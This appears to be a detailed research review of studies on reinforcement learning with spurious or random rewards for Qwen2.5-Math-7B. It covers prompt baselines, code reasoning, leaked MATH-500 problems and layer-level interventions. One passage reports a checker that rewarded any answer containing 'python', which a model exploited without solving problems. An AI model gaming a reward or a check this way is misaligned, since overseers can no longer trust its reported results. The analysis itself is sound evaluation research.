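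Extra code can explain only part of the improvement. If the model had written code in every answer, with no improvement in the code itself, it would have scored only 60.9%. The score with the Latin text is 7.9 points higher than that, and the score without a template is 11.3 points higher, so the answers must also have become better in both cases.

It would help to measure the code share under the Latin prompt. If it stayed near 65%, the model could make almost all of the random-reward gain without writing code more often, and the increase in code during training would look incidental. If it jumped to 90%, the Latin prompt might be an odd way of triggering the habit that Shao and colleagues describe. The measurement should also include accuracy with and without code and the number of answers stuck in loops, because a prompt could raise the score by preventing loops without changing the code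 share.

### How much gain is left

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticised the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared each paper's starting score with figures from the models' developers or from Hochlehnert and colleagues' standard evaluation, without rerunning the models. Their LessWrong summary, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, and the discussion below it give four scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500: 49% in *Spurious Rewards*, 64.3% in the standard evaluation, 64.8% in *Absolute Zero* and 63.6% in SimpleRL-Zoo.

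The prompt table in *Spurious Rewards* supports these higher figures. With the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt, Shao and colleagues got 63.2%, almost the same as SimpleRL-Zoo's own result, and with the Sober prompt they got 61.6%. The reported starting scores therefore seem to differ mainly because of the prompt.

The next table shows how the gains change with the starting score. The scores after training come from Shao and colleagues, who measured them with the default prompt.

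| Reward | Score after training | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% | Gain from 72.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 | +6.3 |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | +27.1 | +12.2 | +4.3 |
| Incorrect label | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 | +1.3 |
| Random | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 | −1.4 |
| Format | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 | −9.0 |

The gain from random rewards shrinks by more than two thirds when measured from the standard evaluation score, and disappears when measured from the score without a template. Correct rewards still produce a gain from either starting point, so they probably do more than undo the effect of a bad prompt. The February 2026 abstract of *Spurious Rewards* still gives the random-reward gain as 21.4 points, measured from the default prompt's score.

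The last two columns compare scores from different prompts, though, which is the main weakness of the critique. A commenter on the LessWrong summary objected that a better evaluation might add about 15 points to the trained models too, in which case the gains would be as large as before. Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should re-evaluate all the models in the same way, but said that as far as they knew the papers had not released their trained weights. (The Spurious Rewards team's follow-up post has a link to models, so this may since have become possible.)

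An equal increase for every model is unlikely. Another 15 points would take the random-reward model to about 86% and the ground-truth model to about 93%. Both scores would exceed the 83.6% that the Qwen team's own assistant gets without a template, even though that assistant had far more training on top of the base model. A smaller increase is quite possible and would restore some of the gain.

Chandak and colleagues argue more broadly that a higher score after reinforcement learning is weak evidence that training improved the model's reasoning if changing the prompt or the generation settings can raise the score as much. This argument doesn't depend on the exact size of the gap.

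### Training from a better start

Shao and colleagues reply that their results in Spurious Rewards are "robust across multiple prompts". They repeated the training with ground-truth, format and random rewards under each of the five prompts for about 150 steps, using the same prompt for training and testing. They report that the runs with the default, "Math Problem" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts converged to similar scores. They suggest that prompts bring out some of the behaviours that reinforcement learning can easily elicit, and that training also brings out others.

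Convergence is good evidence that the final score doesn't depend much on which of these three prompts is used, but not that the gain is robust. If two runs finish at the same score, the one that started higher must have gained less, and the run with SimpleRL-Zoo's prompt started 13.8 points ahead. In the main experiment, the random-reward run had reached 65.0% by step 150. A run with SimpleRL-Zoo's prompt that finished at that score would have gained only 1.8 points from its start of 63.2%.

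If training mostly removes a handicap, runs that start with different handicaps should finish with similar scores, as these did. Shao and colleagues' suggestion about prompts and training also predicts this convergence, so the result can't distinguish between the two explanations. Shao and colleagues don't include the Sober and Latin prompts among those that converged. The Latin run would be the most informative, because it started with the smallest handicap.

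### Can a coin flip undo the harm?

A correct reward could help a model cope with an unfamiliar template, since answers that go wrong because of the template receive less reward. A random reward does not favour correct answers, so something else must move the model towards its better answers.

The template lowers Qwen2.5-7B's score even more than Qwen2.5-Math-7B's, yet in Shao and colleagues' experiments Qwen2.5-7B improved clearly under every reward except the random one. A score lowered by the template is therefore not enough for random rewards to produce a clear gain. The random reward may not have helped because Qwen2.5-7B usually answered in code and did worse that way, so a drift towards its existing habits would not have raised its score.

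Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found this kind of drift in a much simpler problem, a repeated choice between two options with equal average rewards. GRPO came to favour the option it was more likely to choose at the start, while REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, did not. Their mixed results with Qwen2.5-Math-7B suggest the drift is less reliable in language models. They describe the original gains as specific to settings such as "Qwen base models with a chat template".

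### Code as a symptom of recovery

Undoing a prompt's harm still counts as elicitation, because the model could already solve the problems. But the two explanations differ on what training elicits. Shao and colleagues treat code reasoning as a prime example of a useful strategy that training brings out. According to the template explanation, the prompt causes many answers to loop, end without a readable result or go wrong in other ways, and training reduces these faults. Answers with code were less prone to them from the start, so they become more common during training, even if writing code contributes little to the improvement.

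This would explain why answers without code improved so much in the random-reward run, and why incorrect labels still raised the score when answers with Python received no reward. It would also explain the gain from the forced Python sentence, since the Latin text also helped without mentioning a method.

This explanation is weak in one respect, because a "bad mode" could cover almost any kind of poor answer. It would be more convincing if researchers showed that removing the template fixes the same faults as training with random rewards. They could also test the trained model without a template. If random rewards only taught it to cope with the template, it should score about 72%, as it did without a template before training. A clearly higher score would mean that training had added something that changing the prompt does not.

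## Tests for leaked test problems

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score of 72% without a template is weaker evidence of mathematical ability if its training data included the test problems. MATH-500 is public, so a large web crawl probably includes some of its problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* presents the main evidence of a leak, and argues that random rewards raise the score by making the model retrieve memorised answers. The evidence for the leak is very strong, but the evidence that retrieval explains the gains, or the growth in code reasoning, is much weaker.

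### Finishing a question from its opening words

In the partial-prompt test, the researchers gave the model the first 80%, 60% or 40% of each question, without a template, and let it continue the text. They measured how often the model reproduced the rest of the question exactly and how often its continuation contained the right answer.

For example, they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the opening of a problem from AIME 2024, "Find the number of triples of nonnegative integers (a, b, c) satisfying". The model continued with both of the original conditions:

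$$a+b+c=300, \qquad a^2b + a^2c + b^2a + b^2c + c^2a + c^2b = 6{,}000{,}000$$

It then gave the correct answer, 601. A model can't work out the number 6,000,000 from those opening words, however good it is at mathematics.

The table shows how often three base models reproduced the rest of a question exactly after seeing 60% of it.

| Test set | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
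|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 273 of the 500 questions in MATH-500 (54.6%). When given only 40% of each question, it still completed 39.2% of them, while Llama3.1-8B completed 0.6%. None of the three models completed any questions from the two newer sets, AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench.

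Lucky guesses can't explain this. All three models completed only 4% or 5% of LiveMathBench questions when shown 80% of each one, even though the missing part was often just a few predictable words.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports a similar test. When shown 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 58.0% of MATH-500 and none of AIME 2025, while a Llama model stayed near zero on both. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with no mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 12.5% of the questions exactly and the Llama model 19.9%, so the Qwen model isn't simply better at finishing sentences.

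### How the problems could have got through

Part of the leak probably happened before Yang and colleagues filtered test problems out of the mathematics corpus. The parent model, Qwen2.5-7B, could already complete 106 of the MATH-500 questions, and filtering the later corpus couldn't remove what that model had already learned.

The mathematics model completed more than twice as many, so the later corpus may have contained further copies, or the extra training may have made old ones easier for the model to reproduce. The filter discarded a passage only if it overlapped heavily with a test problem, so it could have missed a test problem on a long web page with many others, depending on how the team calculated the overlap. Yang and colleagues also used a language model to "extract and refine" questions and answers from their collected text. A reworded problem would be harder for the filter to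 catch, although rewording can't explain why the model reproduces the original text.

In the Qwen report, Yang and colleagues noticed that MATH's training and test problems are very similar, and they removed the training problems concerned. Chen and colleagues write that the report acknowledges possible contamination because of this similarity. That slightly overstates it, since removing the problems was a precaution and not an admission that test problems remained.

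Chen and colleagues also argue that their own training data is clean. They trained on DeepScaleR, whose questions come from AMC, AIME and two other collections, and Yang and colleagues list none of these four as sources. But that list covers the fine-tuning data for Qwen's assistants, not the undisclosed corpus used to train the base model. It also includes NuminaMath, a collection of 860,000 competition problems that *Reasoning or Memorization?* cites as its source for AMC and AIME questions. Since Qwen2.5-Math-7B can recite many AMC questions, it was probably trained on some of DeepScaleR's questions too.

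Clean training questions would ensure that the model didn't practise MATH-500 problems during reinforcement learning, but the disputed gains on that test could still come from leaked problems. Training on other questions could make the model better at recalling solutions it had memorised earlier.

### Remembered questions and remembered answers

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw only 60% of each MATH-500 question, it answered 53.6% of them correctly, down from 72.2% with whole questions. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell further, from 43.6% to 15.0%. Llama3.1-8B answered only 2.4% correctly from partial questions, but comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B with it exaggerates the difference, because it answered only 1.6% correctly from whole ones.

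There is a more important problem with treating these answers as memorised. Once the model has written out the rest of a question, it has the whole question in front of it and can solve it in the ordinary way. Suppose it solved the 54.6% of questions that it completed exactly at its usual rate of 72.2%. That alone would give

$$0.546 \times 72.2\% = 39.4\%$$

To get the other 14 points, the model would need to answer about 31% of the remaining questions correctly. Some of its completions probably differed from the original only by a word or a symbol, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's 15.0% suggests that a model can sometimes reach the answer without the full question. So the MATH-500 figures show that the model can reproduce many of the questions, but not that it has also memorized the answers.

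The AIME 2024 results are better evidence of remembered answers, because the problems are hard enough that knowing the question isn't much help. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 4 of the 30 correctly whether it saw the whole question or only 80%, 60% or 40% of it. On AIME 2025, it answered 5 correctly with the whole question, 1 with 80% and none with less.

Averaged over 16 attempts without a template, the base model also beat its assistant version on AIME 2024, 18.3% to 12.3%, but scored lower on AIME 2025, 6.9% to 10.4%. Recall of the older problems would produce this reversal, though both test sets are small.

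*Reasoning or Memorization?* includes five full answers to leaked problems in its appendix, all of which use Python. In the answer about triples, the model writes a program that tries the possible values of $a$ and $b$, then gives 601 as its output. The model could not have checked all 45,451 pairs of nonnegative integers with $a+b \le 300$ in the short space between the program and the output, so it either recalled 601 or reached it by steps it didn't write down. Code reasoning can evidently accompany recall, but the researchers chose these examples to illustrate memorisation, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

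*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that training increases recall. It ran the partial-prompt test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with spurious rewards. Scores improved on MATH-500 but not noticeably on LiveMathBench. This could mean that training made memorised text easier to retrieve, or that the model could already recite the questions and training made it better at finishing its answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* makes a related distinction between remembering an answer and learning how to answer.

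### Arithmetic that could not have leaked

*Reasoning or Memorization?* considers whether spurious rewards help Qwen models because the models had seen the test problems or because they are strong at mathematics. The researchers argue that if mathematical strength were the reason, the same rewards should also work on problems the models have never seen. To test this, they built RandomCalculation, a generator of arithmetic problems.

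The generator starts from the integers from 0 to 100 and the fractions, squares and cubes that can be made from them. To make an expression with $i$ steps, it takes one with $j$ steps and one with $i-1-j$ steps, then joins them with a randomly chosen addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The full collection has 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. One of the five-step problems is

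$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2$$

The answer is 8586.00036544592. A model would almost never match all of those digits, so an ordinary reward of 1 or 0 would give it very little to learn from. The researchers instead used a graded reward. For a model's answer $a$ and a correct answer $b$, with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero, the reward is

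$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

In the example above, a model that ignored the fraction and answered 8586 would earn 0.9998. An answer of 8600 would earn 0.499, because it incurs the full first penalty but almost none of the second. A rough estimate therefore earns about half as much as an exact answer.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on the five-step and ten-step problems, using 700 of each for training and 300 for validation. With the graded reward, the average validation reward rose steadily and eventually passed the untrained model's best result from 16 attempts per problem, so training did more than make the model's occasional good answers more common.

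With random rewards or wrong labels, the model stayed near its starting level or made small, unstable gains. The researchers attribute these gains to learning the answer format, and they faded on the ten-step problems. When the researchers inverted the reward, so that good answers received little reward, performance quickly collapsed. They conclude that leakage, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500.

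### Why the clean problems are a poor test of code

The argument leaves out Shao and colleagues' preferred explanation, that the gain depends on how well the model's usual strategy suits the task. Writing unexecuted Python may not suit RandomCalculation. A program can help the model set out a procedure for a word problem, but an arithmetic expression already is the procedure, so copying it into Python gains nothing. If the program only prints the final value, the model must also predict a long decimal in one go, whereas in prose it can write down each intermediate result.

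This isn't certain, because the model can predict long outputs surprisingly well, as it did with the square root of 117. But if code is no better than prose for this task, a random reward could raise the code share to 95% without raising the score. The observed result would then fit both explanations.

The obvious check is to compare the code share on the arithmetic problems before and after training, but *Reasoning or Memorization?* doesn't report these figures. It includes only one answer to a RandomCalculation problem, from a model trained for 300 steps with the graded reward. That answer works through the expression in prose, without code.

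In an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, described in *Checking the Checkers*, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing "python". The model ended up solving 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. By contrast, Shao and colleagues' reward for the same word raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by about 15 points. The low arithmetic score doesn't show that code is bad for arithmetic, because the model could earn full reward by writing "python" without solving the problem.

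The move from MATH-500 to RandomCalculation also changed several other things. The model trained on 700 arithmetic expressions instead of a large set of varied competition questions. The correct reward became graded, and the researchers measured success by average reward instead of the percentage of right answers. Each arithmetic prompt also includes an instruction to work step by step and box the result. Placing that instruction next to the question had already improved the untrained model's results on MATH-500, so random rewards may have had less room to improve results on the arithmetic problems. Any of these changes could have removed the gain, whether or not MATH-500 had leaked.

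A better test would use unleaked problems that the model can already solve fairly often. *Mirage or Method?* identifies two groups of logic puzzles that nearly fit this description. Its partial-prompt tests found no sign of leakage in them, yet the Qwen and Llama models it studied often solved them when allowed several attempts. The paper proposes that spurious rewards depend on this kind of proficiency, which a model can have without having seen the test. *Probe with Participation Trophies* found that random rewards produced large average gains on synthetic word problems in some OLMo checkpoints, so random rewards can work without leaked answers.

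### How much the answers changed

*Reasoning or Memorization?* also uses ROUGE-L to compare the model's answers before and after training. ROUGE-L scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1, based on the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, allowing for gaps.

| Reward | MATH-500 | Five-step arithmetic | Ten-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.555 | 0.225 | 0.193 |
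| Random | 0.601 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
| Incorrect label | 0.563 | 0.251 | 0.279 |

The model's answers to MATH-500 changed much less than its answers to the arithmetic problems, and changed least under random rewards. The researchers infer that training led the model to retrieve memorised answers "rather than stimulating Qwen's existing reasoning patterns like codes". They see further support in the probabilities of the numbers in the model's answers. These were consistently high on MATH-500 before and after training with random rewards, but more spread out on ten-step arithmetic.

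High overlap doesn't count against the code explanation, though, because the model already wrote code in most of its answers. In Shao and colleagues' random-reward run, the model kept the same style on about 60% of the problems, and those answers should look alike. Style can't account for all the differences in the table, because the model kept its style on even more problems in the incorrect-label run, where the overlap was lower.

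The low overlap on arithmetic can be explained without memorization. Those answers are mostly long numbers, and a model that does the operations in a different order, or gets one digit wrong, will write different numbers from then on. Two answers sampled from the untrained model might overlap just as little. *Reasoning or Memorization?* doesn't report that comparison, so its figures can't show how much of the change was due to training.

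The probabilities have a similar weakness. By the time a model states its answer to a MATH-500 problem, its working has usually determined the answer, which is often a short number. The model can give that number a high probability whether it calculated or remembered it.

Retrieval should also greatly change the answers to problems that the model got wrong before training and recalled the solution to afterwards. An average over all 500 problems hides these cases. A more useful test would compare only the answers that went from wrong to right and check whether the new ones match solutions published online.

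### Newer problems with the original training

One way to avoid the problems with RandomCalculation is to train the model as before and change only the test. Shao and colleagues did this in the June 2025 version of their paper, using the 2024 and 2025 AIME. On the 2024 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points with correct rewards, 10.3 with the format reward, and 10.2 each with incorrect labels and random rewards. On the 2025 problems, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards produced changes ranging from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5.

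Leakage would produce this pattern, and *Checking the Checkers* says the gains largely vanished on the newer test. But a gain of 10.2 points on 30 questions is only about three questions. If three questions went from wrong to right and nothing else changed, the standard error of the gain would be about 5.5 points. The difference between 10.2 and 4.5 could easily be chance, while the difference between 10.2 and −0.4 is harder to attribute to chance. The similar gains under three rewards add little certainty, because all three runs used the same 30 questions.

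A low starting score also limits the gain from elicitation. With its template, the untrained model averaged 11.5% on AIME 2024 and 3.5% on AIME 2025. If training made the model 90% more likely to solve problems it could already sometimes solve, its score would rise by about 10 points on AIME 2024 and 3 on AIME 2025. Recall probably inflated the starting score on AIME 2024, but the smaller gain on AIME 2025 isn't separate evidence that training works through recall.

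*Spurious Rewards Paradox* tested a model trained with spurious rewards on LiveMathBench and found only a marginal improvement. It attributes this to effects such as more standard solutions, not to memorised answers. The same difficulty applies to this test, because the untrained model solves fewer than one in ten of the problems.

The study's results on Minerva Math are harder to explain by leakage. Accuracy under spurious rewards shifted most on this benchmark and MATH-500. But in the partial-prompt test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of the 272 Minerva questions after seeing 60% of each. With 80%, it completed eight, and Llama3.1-8B completed six. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen these problems in a form that the partial-prompt test doesn't detect, such as a paraphrase or a solution without the original question. If it hasn't, spurious rewards had a large effect on a benchmark that shows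 almost no sign of having leaked.

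## Tests of whether the written code computes or recalls

Even if Qwen2.5-Math-7B memorised many test problems, it could still be calculating when it writes a program's output. Some of the outputs it writes match what the program would produce, even when the program contains a mistake. Others could not have come from the program.

### New numbers and new wording

Shao and colleagues changed the numbers and then the wording of a question about writing 999 in base six. The reworded version is about counting objects with only the digits 0 to 5.

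| Number | Correct answer | Original wording | Retold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 4343 | Wrong (4323), with code | Right, without code |
| 1000 | 4344 | Right, with code | – |
| 998 | 4342 | Right, with code | Right, without code |
| 100 | 244 | Right, with code | Wrong, without code |

The usual program for this divides by six repeatedly and keeps the remainders:

$$999 = 6 \times 166 + 3, \quad 166 = 6 \times 27 + 4, \quad 27 = 6 \times 4 + 3, \quad 4 = 6 \times 0 + 4$$

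Reading the remainders from last to first gives 4343. This method finds the first digit last, but the model has to write that digit straight away, so it must either do the whole calculation without writing down intermediate results or use another method internally. One wrong digit out of four looks like a calculation error, though a misremembered answer could look the same.

The model's success with new numbers suggests that it calculates the answers rather than recalling them. A model that had only memorised the answer for 999 should get 999 right and the other numbers wrong, which is the opposite of what happened. The result for 100 is stronger evidence than those for 998 and 1000, whose answers differ from 4343 only in the last digit.

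The change in wording fits Shao and colleagues' view that resemblance to training text triggers the model to write code. It doesn't show that the model needs code for the conversion, since the model got 999 right only when it didn't write code. The evidence is seven hand-picked answers, so it can't show how often either pattern occurs.

### Benchmarks of altered problems

Shao and colleagues also write that the model stays accurate when other benchmark questions get new numbers, and they cite earlier work on altered problems. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) allows a larger test of this. It alters MATH problems in two ways, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) says these problems come from the benchmark's hardest level. Simple changes leave the solution method intact, while hard changes alter the wording only slightly but make the original method fail.

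In the base-six example, replacing 999 with 1000 would be a simple change. Asking in which base 999 is written as 1747 would be a hard change, because a program that converts to base six doesn't solve that problem.

Simple changes to a problem can rule out a memorised answer, but not a memorised program. The model could recall a program almost word for word, insert the new number, and calculate only the output. Hard changes would test whether it can write a program that suits a new problem.

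Testing on altered problems would also help explain the gains from random rewards. *MATH-Perturb* describes an earlier benchmark, Functional-MATH, that turns MATH problems into templates for automatically generating versions with different numbers and answers. If training with random rewards raised the score as much on new versions as on the originals, recall of answers couldn't explain the gain. A gain on the originals alone would be strong evidence for recall. This comparison would also avoid the large change of task that makes the RandomCalculation results hard to interpret.

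### Python in answers to leaked problems

When Qwen models were given partial questions in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, some of their answers contained valid Python. The researchers suggest that the training data included public sources where benchmark problems appear with detailed solutions. If so, the models may have learned to write code partly from solutions to the test problems.

The Python in Qwen2.5-Math's answers probably did not come from the MATH benchmark's official solutions, because those are written in ordinary mathematical prose. It must have come from other solutions to the same problems, or from a habit the model learned elsewhere.

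In an answer about the divisors of a number built from two primes, the model works out the result in prose and then writes "Let's confirm this with Python code". *Spurious Rewards Paradox* prints two answers with the same phrase, one about an inequality and one about sharing pencils among bags, and a third, about exponents, with almost the same phrase. This repetition suggests a general habit. In all four answers, the model had already reached the result, so it could have copied the program's "output" from the text above.

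The phrase could also have come from a single source, such as another language model, that solved many benchmark problems in one style. Four examples can't distinguish between these origins.

In other answers, the program comes before the result. Given the opening of an AMC problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the question, which asks for

$$2^3 - 1^3 + 4^3 - 3^3 + \dots + 18^3 - 17^3$$

It then wrote a loop over the nine pairs and gave the correct output, 3159, without working out any of the pairs. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B did something similar with a problem about counting points on a grid. It wrote a program that would have checked 1,681 points, and correctly gave the output as 841.

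As with the AIME problem about triples, the model can't have made these checks one by one. It may have remembered 841, which is plausible because it had just reproduced the question from memory. But the count also has a short formula, $20^2 + 21^2 = 841$, so the model could have calculated the answer without simulating the loop. A correct output for a long program is therefore not enough to show recall.

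### Changing layers inside the network

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* looked for recall inside the model by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on spurious rewards. The researchers also used Llama3.1-8B, OLMo2-7B and the newer Qwen3-8B for comparison. They classed a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and as stable if the model got it right both times.

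The researchers first measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. During training on incorrect labels, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while that of the full text rose. Both measures stayed high on LiveMathBench, and both rose in Llama and OLMo. The researchers take this to mean that training strengthened a shortcut from question to memorised answer.

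They then tried to locate the shortcut in the model. Each of the model's 28 layers has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part (MLP), which researchers often regard as storing knowledge. Copying the trained model's MLP activity into the original model reproduced more of the accuracy gain than copying its attention activity. The effect stayed strong up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21.

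The researchers conclude that layers 18 to 20, which they call the Functional Anchor, trigger the retrieval of a memorised answer. They call the layers from 21 onwards Structural Adapters and think these adjust the model's internal representations to use the retrieved answer. Copying activity from much earlier layers also worked well, so the researchers had to combine this test with others to identify layers 18 to 20.

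The main intervention restored the MLP weights in some layers of the trained model to their values before training. The table shows accuracy on the problems labelled as leaked.

| Model | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Original model | 78% | 50% |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on Minerva Math. Accuracy on the stable problems hardly changed. Much of the gain therefore depends on what training changed in these layers.

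The bottom row conflicts with the labels, which say that the original model got all of these problems wrong. It solved 78% of the MATH-500 group in this experiment. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* attributes the 78% to contamination that existed before training, but this doesn't explain why the model had failed those problems earlier. It may solve many of them on some attempts and not on others.

More importantly, almost any improvement counts as a leak under the rule. If the model stopped repeating itself or started to box its answers properly, the problems it solved as a result would go into the leaked group. The researchers attribute the small gain on LiveMathBench to similar effects, because the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards. These effects could also account for some of the MATH-500 group.

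The LiveMathBench results also complicate the claim that these layers are specialised for recall. Accuracy on the benchmark's "leaked" group stayed at 70% whichever layers the researchers changed, which they present as direct evidence for the claim. But an appendix reports that the benchmark's stable problems were more sensitive to the changes. The model could already solve these supposedly clean problems, so some of these layers may also matter for ordinary reasoning. The researchers attribute the gap in sensitivity to differences between the two groups of problems.

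### Turning neurons up and down

The researchers also changed the activity of ten selected neurons at layer 18. Reducing it lowered accuracy on the contaminated test sets by 3.8 points, and increasing it raised accuracy by 4.4. However, they chose the neurons partly by checking whether each one favoured tokens in the correct answer. Strengthening such neurons makes those tokens more likely, which could raise accuracy whether or not the model had memorised the answer.

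In a later test, the researchers applied the change more selectively. They used a simple classifier to estimate, from the activity at layer 19, whether a question belonged to the leaked group, and halved the activity of 50 neurons only if the score was high enough. They did this for 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that had gone from wrong to right. The model then got 19 of the 79 wrong, which lowered its accuracy on the 128 from 100% to 85.16%.

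Those 19 successes may well have depended on the neurons. The other 109 remained correct, including 60 of the 79 on which the researchers intervened, so the test doesn't show that recall explains most of the gain. Because the score started at 100%, any disturbance could only lower it, so halving 50 randomly chosen neurons would have been a useful comparison.

The classifier never triggered the intervention on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so accuracy didn't change. This shows that the classifier distinguishes these questions from the MATH-500 group, but it doesn't show whether the neurons also contribute to solving new problems.

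*Spurious Rewards Paradox* doesn't analyse code reasoning, measure the share of answers that contain code, or separate those answers from the rest. Its interventions could still help study code reasoning. If resetting layers 18 to 20 also made the model write less Python, those layers might control how the model answers as well as its recall of particular solutions.

### When the program and the answer disagree

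A correct program outputs the answer to the problem, so a model that writes the right output could have calculated it or recalled it. Faulty or incomplete programs are more informative, because a model that follows the program should write a different number from a model that remembers the answer. The table compares six printed programs, and its second column gives the outputs worked out from the code.

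| Program | Output if run | Output the model wrote | Answer to the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 in base six | 4343 | 4323 | 4343 |
| Sum of cubes | 3159 | 3159 | 3159 |
| Inequality, with a mistake in the code | 3.0 | 3 | 4 |
| Fibonacci series, first four terms | 67/40 | 2 | 2 |
| Fibonacci series, 100 terms | About 2 | 2.999999999999996 | 2 |
| Fibonacci series, 20 partial sums | An error | A list rising to 2.519 | 2 |

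The last four come from *Spurious Rewards Paradox*. The inequality problem states that the solution of $-4 < 2(x-1) < 8$ has the form $a < x < b$ and asks for $a + b$. In one attempt, the model solved it in prose and got 4. In another, it began with code that added 1 to the lower bound but not to the upper one, which gave $a = -1$ and $b = 4$. The model gave the output as 3, which is what the faulty program calculates, apart from the decimal point.

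The researchers present this attempt as a failure of retrieval. They found that layers 23 to 25 still favoured the token "4", and took this as partial retrieval of the memorised answer. But 4 is also the value of $b$ in the faulty program, so the same signal could have come from the calculation. The output is easier to explain if the model was following its code.

The Fibonacci problem asks for an infinite sum:

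$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{F_{n+1}}{F_n F_{n+2}} = 2$$

With its neurons unchanged, the model wrote a program that adds only the first four terms. Their sum is 67/40, or 1.675, but the model wrote 2. This looks like recall, or at least like an answer that came from somewhere other than the program. (*Spurious Rewards Paradox* counts this attempt as a failure, although the printed working leads to 2.)

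When the researchers turned the selected neurons down, the model wrote a correct program for the first 100 terms but gave an output close to 3. When they turned the neurons up, the code clearly didn't produce the final answer. The program used an index past the end of its list of Fibonacci numbers, which would have stopped it with an error, but the model still wrote 20 partial sums, most of them above 2, and concluded that the sums "approach 2".

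The inequality output reproduces a mistake in the code, so the model doesn't always ignore its programs, but these examples also show that it doesn't reliably simulate them. They can't show how common each kind of answer is, because the researchers chose them for other purposes and two come from a model with altered neurons.

### Measuring output prediction

Shao and colleagues support their claim that the model predicts outputs precisely with examples, such as the square root of 117. To measure its accuracy, researchers would need to run all the programs in its answers and count how often the real output matches the written one. They should exclude answers where the result already appears above the code, because the model could copy that number without simulating the program.

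*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to train coding models. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on descriptions of programs running step by step. They then trained it to reason about what a program will print for a given input and predict the output. The programs were solutions that strong language models wrote for programming-contest problems, and the inputs came from the contests' public tests. The model receives a reward of +1 if its prediction matches the real output and −1 if it doesn't, with a tolerance of $10^{-5}$ for decimals.

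That study is about coding models, so it doesn't show how accurate Qwen2.5-Math is. Its training also lets a model reason through a program before predicting the output, whereas in the printed Qwen2.5-Math answers the output comes directly after the code. Without that reasoning, the output is much harder to predict for anything longer than a few operations.

A reward based only on the final answer would be 1 for the Fibonacci sum, despite the false output. Training on such a reward could lead the model to write code more often without simulating it more accurately. Random rewards give even less reason to expect the simulation to improve.

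### A habit learned partly from test problems

The model could be both calculating and recalling if, as Shao and colleagues suppose, it saw many code-assisted solutions during pretraining, and some of them were for MATH-500 problems. It would then have learned a general habit of writing code and also memorised some of the outputs. It would write a program for a new problem and try to calculate the result, but for a problem it had seen in pretraining, it might write the same kind of program and remember the result.

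Part of the code-writing habit seems to extend beyond competition mathematics, since Qwen2.5-7B also wrote code on the logic puzzles in *Mirage or Method?*. This makes it less likely that the Qwen models write Python only when they recognise a leaked solution. Llama almost never wrote code on the puzzles before or after training, even on the two kinds where spurious rewards improved its accuracy.

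A mix of computation and recall would fit most of the printed answers. It would account for the repeated phrase about confirming results with Python, the correct outputs for new base-six numbers, and the Fibonacci output that matches the answer but not the program. But this explanation could also fit almost any set of examples, so it needs a test that could prove it wrong.

Researchers could take programs the model wrote for leaked problems and change one number in each so that the correct output is different. They would remove the written output and any earlier statement of the answer, then let the model continue. If it wrote the new output, it would be following the program, whereas the original answer would probably mean it was recalling. Running the test before and after training with random rewards would show whether training strengthens either behavior more than the other.
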